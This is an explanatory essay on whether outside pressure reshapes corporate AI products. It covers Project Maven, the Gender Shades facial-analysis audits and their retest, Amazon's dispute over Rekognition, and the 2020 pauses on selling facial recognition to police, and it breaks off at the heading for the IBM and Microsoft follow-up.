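# Can public and customer pressure redirect corporate AI research toward safer products?

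## What outside pressure is and how to tell whether it worked

After about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applies artificial intelligence (AI) to drone footage (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). Another company took over maintaining Google's algorithms for the military, and the data-analysis firm Palantir later built the program's main software platform (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*).

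The employees had won a concession, which is a change that a firm announces in response to pressure, but they had not ended the work. What followed is called displacement, which means that a disputed project continues at another firm, in another country or under another owner. Because of displacement, a campaign can get everything it asked for from its target and still change little overall.

Outside pressure means any attempt by people who do not run a firm to change what it does. This includes pressure from the firm's own staff, since an engineer can refuse to work on a contract but cannot cancel it. *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) uses the term "private politics" for contests in which activists try to force a company to change its practices without going through lawmakers or law enforcement. In 2000, for example, the environmental group Greenpeace wanted Coca-Cola to stop using hydrofluorocarbons,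 refrigerant gases that warm the climate, in its dispensing machines. Greenpeace called a boycott shortly before the Sydney Olympics, which Coca-Cola was sponsoring, instead of lobbying the Australian government or the US Congress. It also offered the public a poster of the company's polar bears on a melting ice cap to paste on the machines. Coca-Cola announced that it would eliminate the gases from its refrigeration by the 2004 Athens Games.

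### Who applies the pressure

Consumers can pressure a firm by not buying its products. Baron considers a firm most exposed to this when it sells consumer goods and buyers can easily switch brands, as with gasoline. AI products fit that description only partly. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) lists several reasons users stay with a product, including the time it takes to learn new software, the photos and files they would have to move, and the friends or colleagues who remain on the old service. AI is also often just one part of a product that people value for other reasons, such as a video site whose recommendation algorithm they dislike.

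Business customers are companies and governments that buy a product for their own operations or to resell it. There are fewer of them than individual consumers, and each one matters more to the seller. Pressure can also pass along a chain of business partners. In 2020 investors in FedEx, a major partner of the Washington Redskins football team, pushed the company to call for a new team name, and the team agreed to change it.

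A company's investors can vote on shareholder resolutions, which generally do not bind management, or try to replace the directors, but neither is easy. Cihon and colleagues cite a count of 205 activist investor campaigns in 2019, which won only 76 board seats. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders hold most of the votes without owning most of the shares. A proposal there for a board committee on risks to society failed partly because the founders did not support it.

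Journalists and external auditors (people who test a product independently of its maker) supply facts for others to act on. Google's staff protests of 2018 tended to start when someone leaked a project to the press. After the story appeared, colleagues, who no longer had to risk disclosing the project themselves, signed an open letter. Campaign groups choose the target and frame the demand. They can cooperate with a company, which limits them to what its managers will accept, or confront it, which can harden the managers' opposition.

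### How pressure can hurt a firm

Lost revenue is the most obvious cost. In 1995 Greenpeace led protests against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil storage structure, in deep water. During the boycott that followed, sales at Shell's German filling stations fell by 20 to 30 percent, and by as much as 40 percent in some areas, according to Baron. Shell gave up the plan that June.

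People who never bought a company's product can still damage its reputation. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, studied boycotts of companies in the United States from 1990 to 2005 and distinguished "market disruption", measured by falls in share price, from "mediated disruption", measured by national press coverage. Public demonstrations and celebrity endorsements increased coverage but had no effect on the share price, which depended more on the type of company activists targeted. Companies ranked highly for reputation suffered smaller market losses at first but attracted more coverage. Continuing coverage then led to further market losses, so a boycott that had little initial effect on the share price could still lower it later.

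A firm may also find it harder to hire and keep staff. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) attributes the early successes of AI workers' activism to a shortage of specialists, when people with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers. Belfield expected this bargaining power to weaken if the supply of specialists outgrew demand, or if firms turned from research to routine implementation. It was limited even in 2018, when Amazon kept using AI for oil extraction after about 6,000 employees asked it to stop.

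Public pressure can also work through the threat of legislation. A scandal can get legislators' attention, and a company that makes concessions early may persuade them that they don't need to act. When *The New York Times* exposed Clearview, a facial recognition company that had scraped personal photos from the web, technology companies took legal action against it and advocacy groups lobbied the US government to intervene.

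Large AI companies warn their investors about all four kinds of harm. Microsoft's annual report of July 2026 warns of "backlash from customers, government entities, advocacy groups, employees", says that damage to its reputation could hurt its results and recruitment, and notes that laws may force it to modify products. Alphabet (2025) likewise warns that the ethical and legal challenges of AI products could harm its brands and demand. These warnings are weak evidence that outside pressure influences companies, because US securities rules require companies to disclose risks and the lists are long. Cihon and colleagues also found that AI took up only a small portion of the disclosures by the four big technology companies they examined.

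### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways dissatisfied people respond, which he called exit and voice. Exit means leaving, as when a customer switches brands, an engineer resigns or an investor sells. Voice means complaining in order to "change, rather than escape from" a bad situation. Exit hurts the firm immediately, but managers learn little from it about what is wrong, because most people who leave have no interest in improving what they left. Managers can learn what is wrong from complaints, though they can also ignore them.

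People who can easily leave often do not bother to complain, but managers take a complaint more seriously when they believe the person making it could leave. Belfield applies this reasoning to AI staff, many of whom could find similarly well-paid jobs elsewhere. Hirschman also expected voice to work best where a few buyers account for a large share of sales, so one government department may have more influence than thousands of separate subscribers.

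Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, built a model in which customers are more likely to complain in concentrated markets, and tested it on tweets to the major US airlines. Since a few large companies dominate much of the AI sector, the same logic suggests that AI customers would complain a good deal, including those who keep using the products.

### Four levels of response

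A firm under pressure can respond at four levels. The Burger King example below comes from King, the BP example from Baron, and the two Google examples from Cihon and colleagues.

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | What the firm says about its conduct or intentions | In 1990, two months into a boycott over the shows it sponsored, Burger King bought newspaper advertisements defending "traditional American values on television" |
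| Sales policy | Who may buy or use the product, which itself stays as it was | Google discontinued its Glass headset after complaints about privacy, then relaunched it for industrial and professional users only |
| Product change | What the product does, or how well it does it | After Google Photos labeled a person with dark skin as a gorilla, Google removed the labels for gorillas and other primates |
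| Research change | What the firm pays its scientists and engineers to work on | BP built up a large business developing solar equipment while it sought better relations with environmental groups |

The Google Photos case shows how much the last two levels can differ. Google kept the insult from recurring by deleting a label, which did not require building a classifier that recognized dark-skinned people reliably.

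Statements and sales policies usually come first because they cost least. Joseph Luders, a scholar of the US civil rights movement, proposed that the target of a protest weighs disruption costs, which the protest imposes, against concession costs, which the target would bear by giving in. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out the four predicted results. A target gives way when disruption costs are high and concession costs are low, and resists when the reverse holds. If both are low, it follows local custom, and if both are high, it vacillates between token concessions, negotiation and repression. A company that faces an angry public over a profitable product has high costs of both kinds, so it has good reason to look for a concession that quiets the protest without changing the product.

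A company can respond to pressure with a statement, a sales policy, a product change or new research, and each is usually harder to make and reverse than the one before. A statement takes little more than the time to draft it. A sales policy gives up the revenue from excluded buyers, but the company keeps the code and the team, so management can resume sales with a single decision. To change a product, engineers have to rebuild and retest it, and reversing the change may take the same work again. New research needs people, data and several years of accumulated skill, and by then the firm employs staff with a reason to defend it. But refusing one very large government buyer can cost more than a redesign, and a programmer can switch off some software safeguards in an afternoon.

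Turner and De Fazio tested Luders's scheme on Northern Ireland in 1968, when Prime Minister Terence O'Neill answered civil rights marches with a five-point plan. The plan abolished the company vote but did not grant universal suffrage in local elections, a central demand. This partial concession divided the movement. Moderates called a truce, while a more radical student group planned another march. The scheme was less accurate for William Craig, the home affairs minister, who kept resisting when it predicted that he would waver. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the scheme should also account for ideology and emotion, which may well apply to a company founder with strong convictions too.

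The public also has the most trouble influencing research. Cihon and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into research and design, testing, launch, and operation, and argue that an effort has no effect on any system unless it changes at least one of these phases. Published principles can fail to change any of them. Consumers and reporters mostly notice systems already in use, though their scrutiny sometimes influences research. For example, an investigation by the news organization ProPublica into software that predicted reoffending was credited with turning researchers' attention to fairness. More often, researchers themselves are best placed to influence research, since they have wide freedom in some corporate labs and care about the norms of their field. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required papers to include a statement of their social impact.

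### Four questions about any campaign

1. What did the campaigners demand? Without a record of this, a company can present a small favor as a settlement. In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson demanded that the brewer Anheuser-Busch place 15 percent of its deposits, wholesalerships and purchasing with Black-owned businesses. The dispute ended the next year with a meeting, after which Jackson put the earlier criticism down to a possible "failure of communication".
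2. Which level changed: a statement, a sales policy, the product or the research?
3. Is the change still in force? A concession is durable if it outlives public attention, and the number of years matters. Google's 2018 promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance lasted less than seven.
4. Who took up the work? If a rival did, the harm may have moved elsewhere without shrinking.

### The problem of cause

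Good answers to these questions still don't show whether the pressure caused the change. Baron (2001), in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, distinguishes companies that act for profit, out of altruism or in response to an activist's threat, though the act itself can be the same. Any of these motives could explain BP's environmental program. One of the chief executive's assistants explained that gasoline prices differ little between brands, so a company with a poor record might lose customers to its competitors.

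Firms sometimes agree to do what they had already planned, or promise not to do what they never intended. In April 2018, 50 researchers declared a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology over a center they feared was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. The institute soon said it would not work on such weapons. Belfield cites this as an example of organizing within the AI community, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the institute dropped a plan or never had one.

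Lawsuits and proposed laws also make it harder to tell whether public pressure worked. If a company redesigns a product while it is fighting a court case and legislators are debating a bill, a boycott in the same months may have contributed little to the change. Competitors also influence one another. Cihon and colleagues note that each of the companies that stopped selling facial recognition to US police in 2020 might have done so without the others' example.

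Pressure can just as easily get too little credit. Baron observes that many firms adopt policies early to avoid becoming targets, much as Congress rewrites bills that a president might veto. A count of campaigns misses those changes, as well as delayed effects such as improvements in governance after a shareholder resolution has failed. But the boycotts people remember are generally the ones that worked, and Baron suspects a full record would show that most boycotts failed.

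Turner and De Fazio could read cabinet minutes and internal letters to see what had influenced Northern Ireland's ministers. Companies seldom release such records, so judgments about whether pressure worked tend to rest on timing and on what executives choose to say. The evidence that pressure worked is fairly strong for Shell, which defended its plan until the boycott was at its height and then abandoned it within weeks. The evidence is often weaker, as with Google's withdrawal from Maven. Castelino described it as a response to internal protest, while The Next Web (2019) wrote only that employee pushback was "allegedly" the reason.

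### Disagreement over what is safer

Greenpeace clearly won when Shell abandoned deep-sea disposal, but people disputed whether this was better for the sea. The chairman of Shell Germany maintained that studies had found deep-sea disposal to be the best option for the environment. Greenpeace's representative replied that an ordinary motorist who had been fined for dumping a can in a lake would not follow the technical details.

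Military AI divides people more sharply. Its critics fear that faster targeting will encourage more strikes, and that killing through screens will make soldiers less aware of what they are doing. Its defenders expect better intelligence to spare civilians. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul during the 2021 withdrawal, a member of the Maven team said resistance at Google had delayed technology that would have saved them. A Google engineer who had opposed the project complained that people who say military AI will save lives do not really specify how. Kraus, who reports both views, considers the net effect of automated warfare on civilian deaths unclear. Until that is settled, people will disagree about whether a skilled firm's departure from military work improves or reduces safety.

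## Gender Shades and the effect of publishing error rates for named products

Measuring a product before and after public pressure makes it easier to judge whether the pressure worked. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) published error rates for face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. Joy Buolamwini was then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research. All three firms had released new versions by that summer, and a retest in August found far fewer errors.

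### The audit

The software does gender classification, which means it labels a photograph of a face "male" or "female". This differs from face recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. Gender classification has only two possible answers, so the results are easy to score, and random guessing would be right half the time.

Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two existing collections of test photographs and found that 80 and 86 percent of the people in them had lighter skin. A product could do well on such a collection and still fail often on darker faces. They therefore built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries whose parliaments had many women. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and the researchers grouped the three lightest as "lighter" and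 the three darkest as "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the three commercial services, which gave the wrong label at these rates:

| Firm | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

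Overall accuracy was between 88 and 94 percent, which a company could have presented as good enough to sell. But darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the test set and at least 61 percent of each firm's errors.

The gap persisted when Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at the South African portraits, which were of high quality and included people of many skin types. They checked this because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Every mistake Microsoft's software made on the South African portraits was on a darker-skinned woman. Buolamwini and Gebru were more cautious about the cause, suggesting that skin color itself might matter less than facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the firms' training data.

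*Gender Shades* called for companies to report accuracy separately for each group and work to close the gaps. The companies received the results on December 19, 2017, in a version that did not name them. *The New York Times* reported the study on February 9, 2018, and Buolamwini presented it at a conference two weeks later with the companies named. Security researchers similarly give software makers time to fix a flaw before telling the public about it.

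### The retest

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the three services again on August 21, 2018. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company, neither of which *Gender Shades* had named. This made the study a kind of natural experiment, a comparison in which the researchers do not control who receives the treatment, which in this case was being publicly named.

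| Firm | Named in *Gender Shades* | Error, all faces, 2017 | Error, all faces, 2018 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

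Raji and Buolamwini describe the improvement for darker-skinned women as a "17.7% - 30.4% reduction in error". These figures are percentage points, the old error rate minus the new one. In relative terms, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by about 93 percent, Face++'s by about 88 percent and IBM's by about half.

Of the four levels of response, this was a product change, and a more thorough one than Google's removal of the gorilla label from Google Photos. It also cost the firms little in sales, since a more accurate service is easier to sell. Raji and Buolamwini think that naming several competitors at once added to the pressure, because no firm wanted to be the only one that had not fixed the problem.

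The comparison with Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, supports this explanation. Their overall error rates in 2018 were higher than Microsoft's a year earlier, but lower than IBM's and Face++'s at that time. If the whole industry had been improving at the same speed, Amazon and Kairos should have done better than that.

But the comparison covers only five firms, and nobody assigned them to the two groups at random. Buolamwini and Gebru chose their targets partly for market share. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because its chief executive had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, so Kairos knew about the audit and had some reason to react to it. More seriously, nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast as the other three firms from a worse starting point.

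Some of the improvement was probably already under way. One vendor, apparently IBM, told MIT News that its new model had taken eight to nine months and was not specifically a response to the paper. That would put the start of the work in mid-2017, months before the firms received the audit results. IBM released its new version only 66 days after receiving them, which also suggests an early start. The evidence that the audit had an effect is stronger for Microsoft and Face++, which released their updates one day apart, about six months after the researchers contacted them. Microsoft and IBM both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, so they at least wanted to be seen responding to it.

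### Firms fix what auditors measure

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) asked whether fairness had improved on tasks other than gender classification. In October 2019 they tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited before, on photographs of 80 celebrities. They measured how accurately each service classified gender, estimated age, named the celebrity, detected a smile and located the face. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups each service handled best and worst, with people again grouped by skin type and sex.

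| Firm | Gender | Age | Name | Smile | Finding the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 | 3.90 | 8.02 | 4.25 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 | 6.71 | 9.75 | 0.75 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 | 10.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

Microsoft and Amazon had their smallest gaps in gender classification, the one task for which researchers had publicly audited them, while Clarifai had its largest gap on that task. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may motivate companies to fix problems only in the tasks that auditors test.

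A plausible reason for this is that a published error rate embarrasses managers and gives engineers a specific number to reduce. They can collect more photographs of the group that did badly, retrain the model and show that the number has fallen. Nobody outside the company can see the errors on other tasks, so fixing them brings no public credit and takes time from the engineers' other work.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. Raji and colleagues tested each service once, so they measured the gaps in 2019 and not how much each had shrunk. Microsoft and Amazon also classified gender correctly more than 99 percent of the time, which leaves little room for any gap. Estimating age was much harder, and the lighter-skinned women averaged 32 while the darker-skinned men averaged 41, which may explain some of the 29-point gaps. Amazon's gap in finding faces was nearly as small as its gap in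 gender classification, even though no earlier audit had covered that task.

The results show that Microsoft's improvement lasted at least 20 months after publication and held up on a different set of photographs. But publishing error rates for some firms had not fixed the rest of the market, where a developer could still buy a service with a 19-point gap.

Firms can also respond by making their products harder to test. IBM removed facial recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its facial recognition product behind an expensive paywall after Raji and Buolamwini tested it. Raji and colleagues point out that business customers might keep using a product that outsiders can no longer afford to examine. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) compares audits of algorithms with those in finance, environmental protection and health, and concludes that audits alone are unlikely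 to hold companies accountable without institutions designed to support them. Few AI audits have led to product changes as visible as those from *Gender Shades*.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon, whose Rekognition service analyzes images and video, disputed the retest as soon as it appeared in January 2019. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at the company's cloud division, called the findings misleading. He mainly argued that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which police do not use to identify suspects, and that its error rate does not measure how well the separate recognition feature works. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made the same argument against the press coverage in its *Note to Press* (2019).

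Wood also objected to how the researchers had scored the answers. Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each result, and Amazon advised police to use only matches with a score of at least 99 percent. Raji and Buolamwini had counted whichever label scored higher, however uncertain it was. This choice can greatly affect the measured error rate. Because IBM counted only answers above 99 percent confidence in its own version of the test, it reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17 percent that Raji and Buolamwini found.

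Wood added that the study had used an outdated version of Rekognition, which Amazon had improved in November. Amazon had then run its own test on more than 12,000 photographs of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. The researchers had run their test in August, before the update. Still, if Amazon's account is right, the company had improved its product before the study naming it came out. The improvement may have been a response to criticism from civil liberties groups, or it may have been routine.

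Buolamwini answered these points in a post, which Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarizes. She argued that not all customers move to the newest version and that software can be highly confident and still wrong. Amazon had not published the makeup of its own test set, so outsiders could not check its result. A statement to Gizmodo from a spokesperson for the Washington County Sheriff's Office, a Rekognition customer, supported her point about confidence scores: "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later said that it used the software only for leads and that officers made the decisions.

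Twenty-six researchers then defended the audit in an open letter. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reports their argument that bias in facial analysis is a reason to worry about facial recognition too, since the technologies are related. They also criticized Amazon for testing by ethnicity, because people of the same ethnicity can have very different skin colors.

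Amazon was right that an error rate for guessing gender is not an error rate for identifying suspects. But later that year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, found that the broader worry was justified. It tested 189 algorithms from most of the industry. One of the tasks was verification, or deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False positives, where the software mistakes two people for one, were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women regularly had the highest rates. These figures describe software from 2019, not products on sale today. They show that improvements in gender classification did not guarantee similar improvements in face recognition, where a mistake can lead police to the wrong person.

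### When accuracy is not the main danger

A system that makes fewer mistakes about darker-skinned people is also better at tracking them. Buolamwini (2019) told a committee of the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* that face-based tools can be abused "regardless of accuracy", and cited China's use of facial recognition to profile a minority. She also pointed to a report that IBM had equipped New York police to search video footage by skin tone. Software that judges skin color correctly could help police single people out in this way.

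Raji and colleagues raise a similar problem with the task in *Gender Shades*. Software that sorts everyone into male and female can harm transgender people even when its answers match the test labels, so an audit that measures accuracy may make a harmful product look acceptable. Improving accuracy can also require more faces to train on. IBM built a more diverse dataset from photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr without the consent of the people in them. Another company made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for access to millions of citizens' faces.

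The companies saw more good in the technology. Wood credited facial recognition with helping fight child trafficking and reunite missing children with their parents. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, acknowledged the risk of mass surveillance and supported regulation, but said a ban on all government use would be "cruel in its humanitarian effect".

The firms were much less willing to restrict how customers used their products than to improve them. In late 2018 Buolamwini and the Georgetown Center on Privacy & Technology launched the Safe Face Pledge, which asked companies to address bias and prevent abuse of facial analysis, including any lethal use. Very few vendors signed, and many prominent ones declined when approached directly. Signing could have lost them customers, whereas lower error rates made the same product more attractive to all buyers, including police. By May 2019 Buolamwini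 was asking Congress for a moratorium on police use, but IBM, Microsoft and Amazon did not announce halts of their own until the protests of June 2020.

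## The 2020 halts on selling facial recognition to police

Within four days in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would stop selling facial recognition, either altogether or to the police. Fixing the errors that auditors had reported made the products easier to sell, but campaigners now wanted the companies to turn customers away.

Police use facial recognition in two main ways, which *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) calls retrospective and live. In a retrospective search, officers compare a picture of an unknown person, such as a frame from a shop's security camera, with a database of mugshots. A live system checks everyone who walks past a camera against a watch list. Either way, the software gives only a probable match, and an officer has to decide whether it is right.

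### Two years of pressure on Amazon

The campaign began in May 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) released emails between Amazon and local police, obtained through freedom of information requests. ACLU of Northern California's *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement* reported that Amazon had helped two agencies start using Rekognition, its facial recognition system. Orlando, Florida, used it to search for people in footage from the city's street cameras. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, built an app that let deputies compare any picture with 300,000 faces. Willamette Week's *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff* (2018) reported that deputies used the app as many as 20 times a day.

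The ACLU and 35 other organizations demanded that Amazon stop supplying its facial recognition software, Rekognition, to governments. By June 18, they had nearly 70 groups and more than 150,000 petition signatures, according to the ACLU's *Letter from Shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (2018). Nineteen shareholders also wrote to Bezos, worried that Amazon might sell the software to authoritarian governments.

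Amazon employees then circulated their own letter (Gray, 2018, *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement*). They asked the company to stop selling Rekognition to police and to remove Palantir from its cloud because Palantir worked with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency. More than 450 employees had signed by October, according to The Sociable's *450 Amazon employees tell Bezos to kick Palantir off AWS* (2018). Amazon referred reporters to a post by Matt Wood, who argued that a promising technology should not be banned just because bad actors might someday misuse it.

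In July the ACLU ran a test of Amazon's Rekognition that cost $12.33, described in Snow (2018), *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The group loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into the software and searched them for every sitting member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default settings. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. Nearly 40 percent of the false matches were of people of color, who made up about 20 percent of Congress. The software therefore misidentified roughly one in ten members of color and one in 25 white members.

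Unlike the published audits of gender classification, this test covered the task that police perform. Its weakness was that it used the default confidence threshold, which accepted less certain matches than Amazon recommended for police. But Washington County's deputies set no threshold, so the test may have been closer to real use than Amazon's advice was.

Investors had little success at Amazon. At the 2019 annual meeting, a proposal to ban sales to governments won 2.4 percent of the vote, and one for a study of Rekognition's effect on civil rights won 27.5 percent, according to *Amazon facial recognition ban won just 2% of shareholder vote* (Dastin, 2019). Excluding the 16 percent of votes that Bezos controlled, support for the study was 37 percent, according to *In Strong Showing for First-of-its-Kind Shareholder Proposal* by Open MIC, which organized the proposal. Support for similar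 proposals rose to 31.9 percent in 2020 and 34.3 percent at the following meeting, according to PRI's *Rekognition*, but never reached a majority.

### Three announcements in four days

A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, on May 25, 2020, and protests against police racism spread across the United States. IBM announced its halt on June 8, Amazon on June 10 and Microsoft on June 11. The three companies promised quite different things, though news reports often grouped them together.

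| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stopped | Offering "general purpose" facial recognition and analysis software | Police use of its facial recognition | Sales of facial recognition |
| For whom | All customers | Police, with named anti-trafficking and missing-children groups exempt | US police departments |
| Until when | No end date | One year | Until a national law "grounded in human rights" |
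| What it stood to lose | A business without significant revenue | A few known police customers, one paying $6 to $12 a month | No current sales to US police |

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced the company's decision in a letter to five members of Congress, which the commentary *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reproduces. Krishna opposed using any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. But the halt covered only "general purpose" facial recognition, which left IBM free to build it for a particular client, so Biometric Update's *IBM pulls face biometrics and questions their use by law enforcement* described the company as "mostly" leaving the business. IBM also continued to support existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

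Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* announced a halt that the company hoped would give Congress time to pass rules. Amazon exempted organizations including Marinus Analytics, which supplies law enforcement with tools for investigating human trafficking, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon pauses sale of facial biometrics to police*. Some police work could therefore continue to use Rekognition through an intermediary from the first day.

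Brad Smith announced Microsoft's decision at an online event held by The Washington Post. In *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, Vanian (2020) reports that Smith acknowledged the company was not then selling facial recognition to US police departments. EFF, a digital rights group, recalled that Microsoft said in 2019 it had refused to sell the technology to a California agency for use in body and car cameras. Microsoft was therefore publicly committing to an existing practice.

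None of the three companies gave up much money. IBM's facial recognition business brought in no significant revenue, according to a CNBC report cited in a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. Washington County paid Amazon $6 to $12 a month, according to Privacy International's *Amazon provides low-cost automated facial recognition to US police*. All three companies thus fit Luders's prediction that a target gives way when it loses a lot from protest and would lose little by conceding. However, Amazon's future sales might have been worth far more than its existing ones, since agencies in California and Arizona had also shown interest.

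### How much the campaign contributed

The companies gave different explanations. IBM's CEO, Arvind Krishna, named Floyd and two other Black Americans who had been killed. Amazon cited progress in Congress and, as AWSInsider (2020) noted, did not mention the protests. The ACLU (2020) credited pressure, saying that Amazon had taken two years to reach this point. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* also credited investors and the researchers who had published error rates.

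The protests probably explain the timing of Amazon's decision. The company had defended police sales for two years, then suspended them 16 days after Floyd's death. The earlier campaign had publicized those sales and given Amazon a specific demand to meet. The evidence that protest forced a decision is weaker for IBM. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that IBM had decided over several months, and the company had removed facial recognition from its public service the previous September. The protests may have mainly affected how IBM presented a decision it had largely made.

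Some campaigners thought the announcements were for show. Thorbecke (2020), in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*, reported that they called Amazon's pause a "public relations stunt". The ACLU welcomed Microsoft's decision but objected that the company was also backing a California bill that the ACLU believed would expand police use of the technology.

### Amazon's pledge since 2020

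Congress passed no law within the year, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely, with no condition for ending it. A spokesperson declined to give further details, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*.

Amazon had also narrowed the moratorium's wording. Its announcement covered "police use" without saying what kind. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that archived copies of Amazon's terms of service did not mention the moratorium on June 24, 2020. From June 26, the terms limited the moratorium to criminal investigations. They now restrict one feature, face comparison, and allow police to use it to find missing people.

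The limits became important in January 2024, when reporters noticed a new entry in the Justice Department's list of its AI systems. The FBI was starting "Project Tyr", which would adapt Rekognition to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images and video. FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reports that neither Amazon nor the department would say whether the FBI could use the facial recognition features. The FBI had tried Rekognition's face matching on surveillance footage in a pilot that began in 2018.

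Amazon replied that it was false to suggest it had relaxed the moratorium, which concerned police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations. It added that Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces and that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation. Its account is technically plausible, because detecting an object such as a gun and analyzing a face require separate permissions. But Amazon did not explain whether the FBI, which investigates crimes, counts as a police department. Matt Cagle, an ACLU attorney, said that supplying the Justice Department would raise serious questions about whether Amazon had broken its promise. The public record does not establish whether the FBI used the software on faces.

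In Britain, former employee Charles Forrest made a more direct accusation, alleging in a lawsuit that Amazon had broken the moratorium by selling Rekognition to UK police. According to documents from the case, the Police National Database had run the software on millions of mugshots, and police body cameras and a young offenders' institution also used it. Biometric Update had not verified the documents, and its article *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reported that some seemed to treat any use of Amazon's cloud as use of Rekognition. Forrest also accused Amazon of indirectly supplying facial recognition to Russia. Amazon denied both accusations. An employment tribunal was due to rule on Forrest's dismissal on June 14, 2024, but did not rule on time.

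Amazon's moratorium on police use of facial recognition never covered armies. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud for facial recognition, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* notes that the leaked documents do not establish that Rekognition led to any particular arrest. Amazon said it cannot see what customers run on its cloud. If so, it would also struggle to tell whether police were following its terms, so the moratorium depends heavily on customers' honesty.

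Meanwhile, Amazon has expanded its police business in other ways. Biometric Update's *Amazon's quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance* describes internal emails in which Amazon's cloud sales staff promoted other companies' products to West Coast agencies, including Veritone's video search and face tracking. Amazon has also offered to help agencies find grants to pay for such tools. It can earn money from hosting police surveillance while still withholding its own face comparison feature.

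### IBM and Microsoft since 2020

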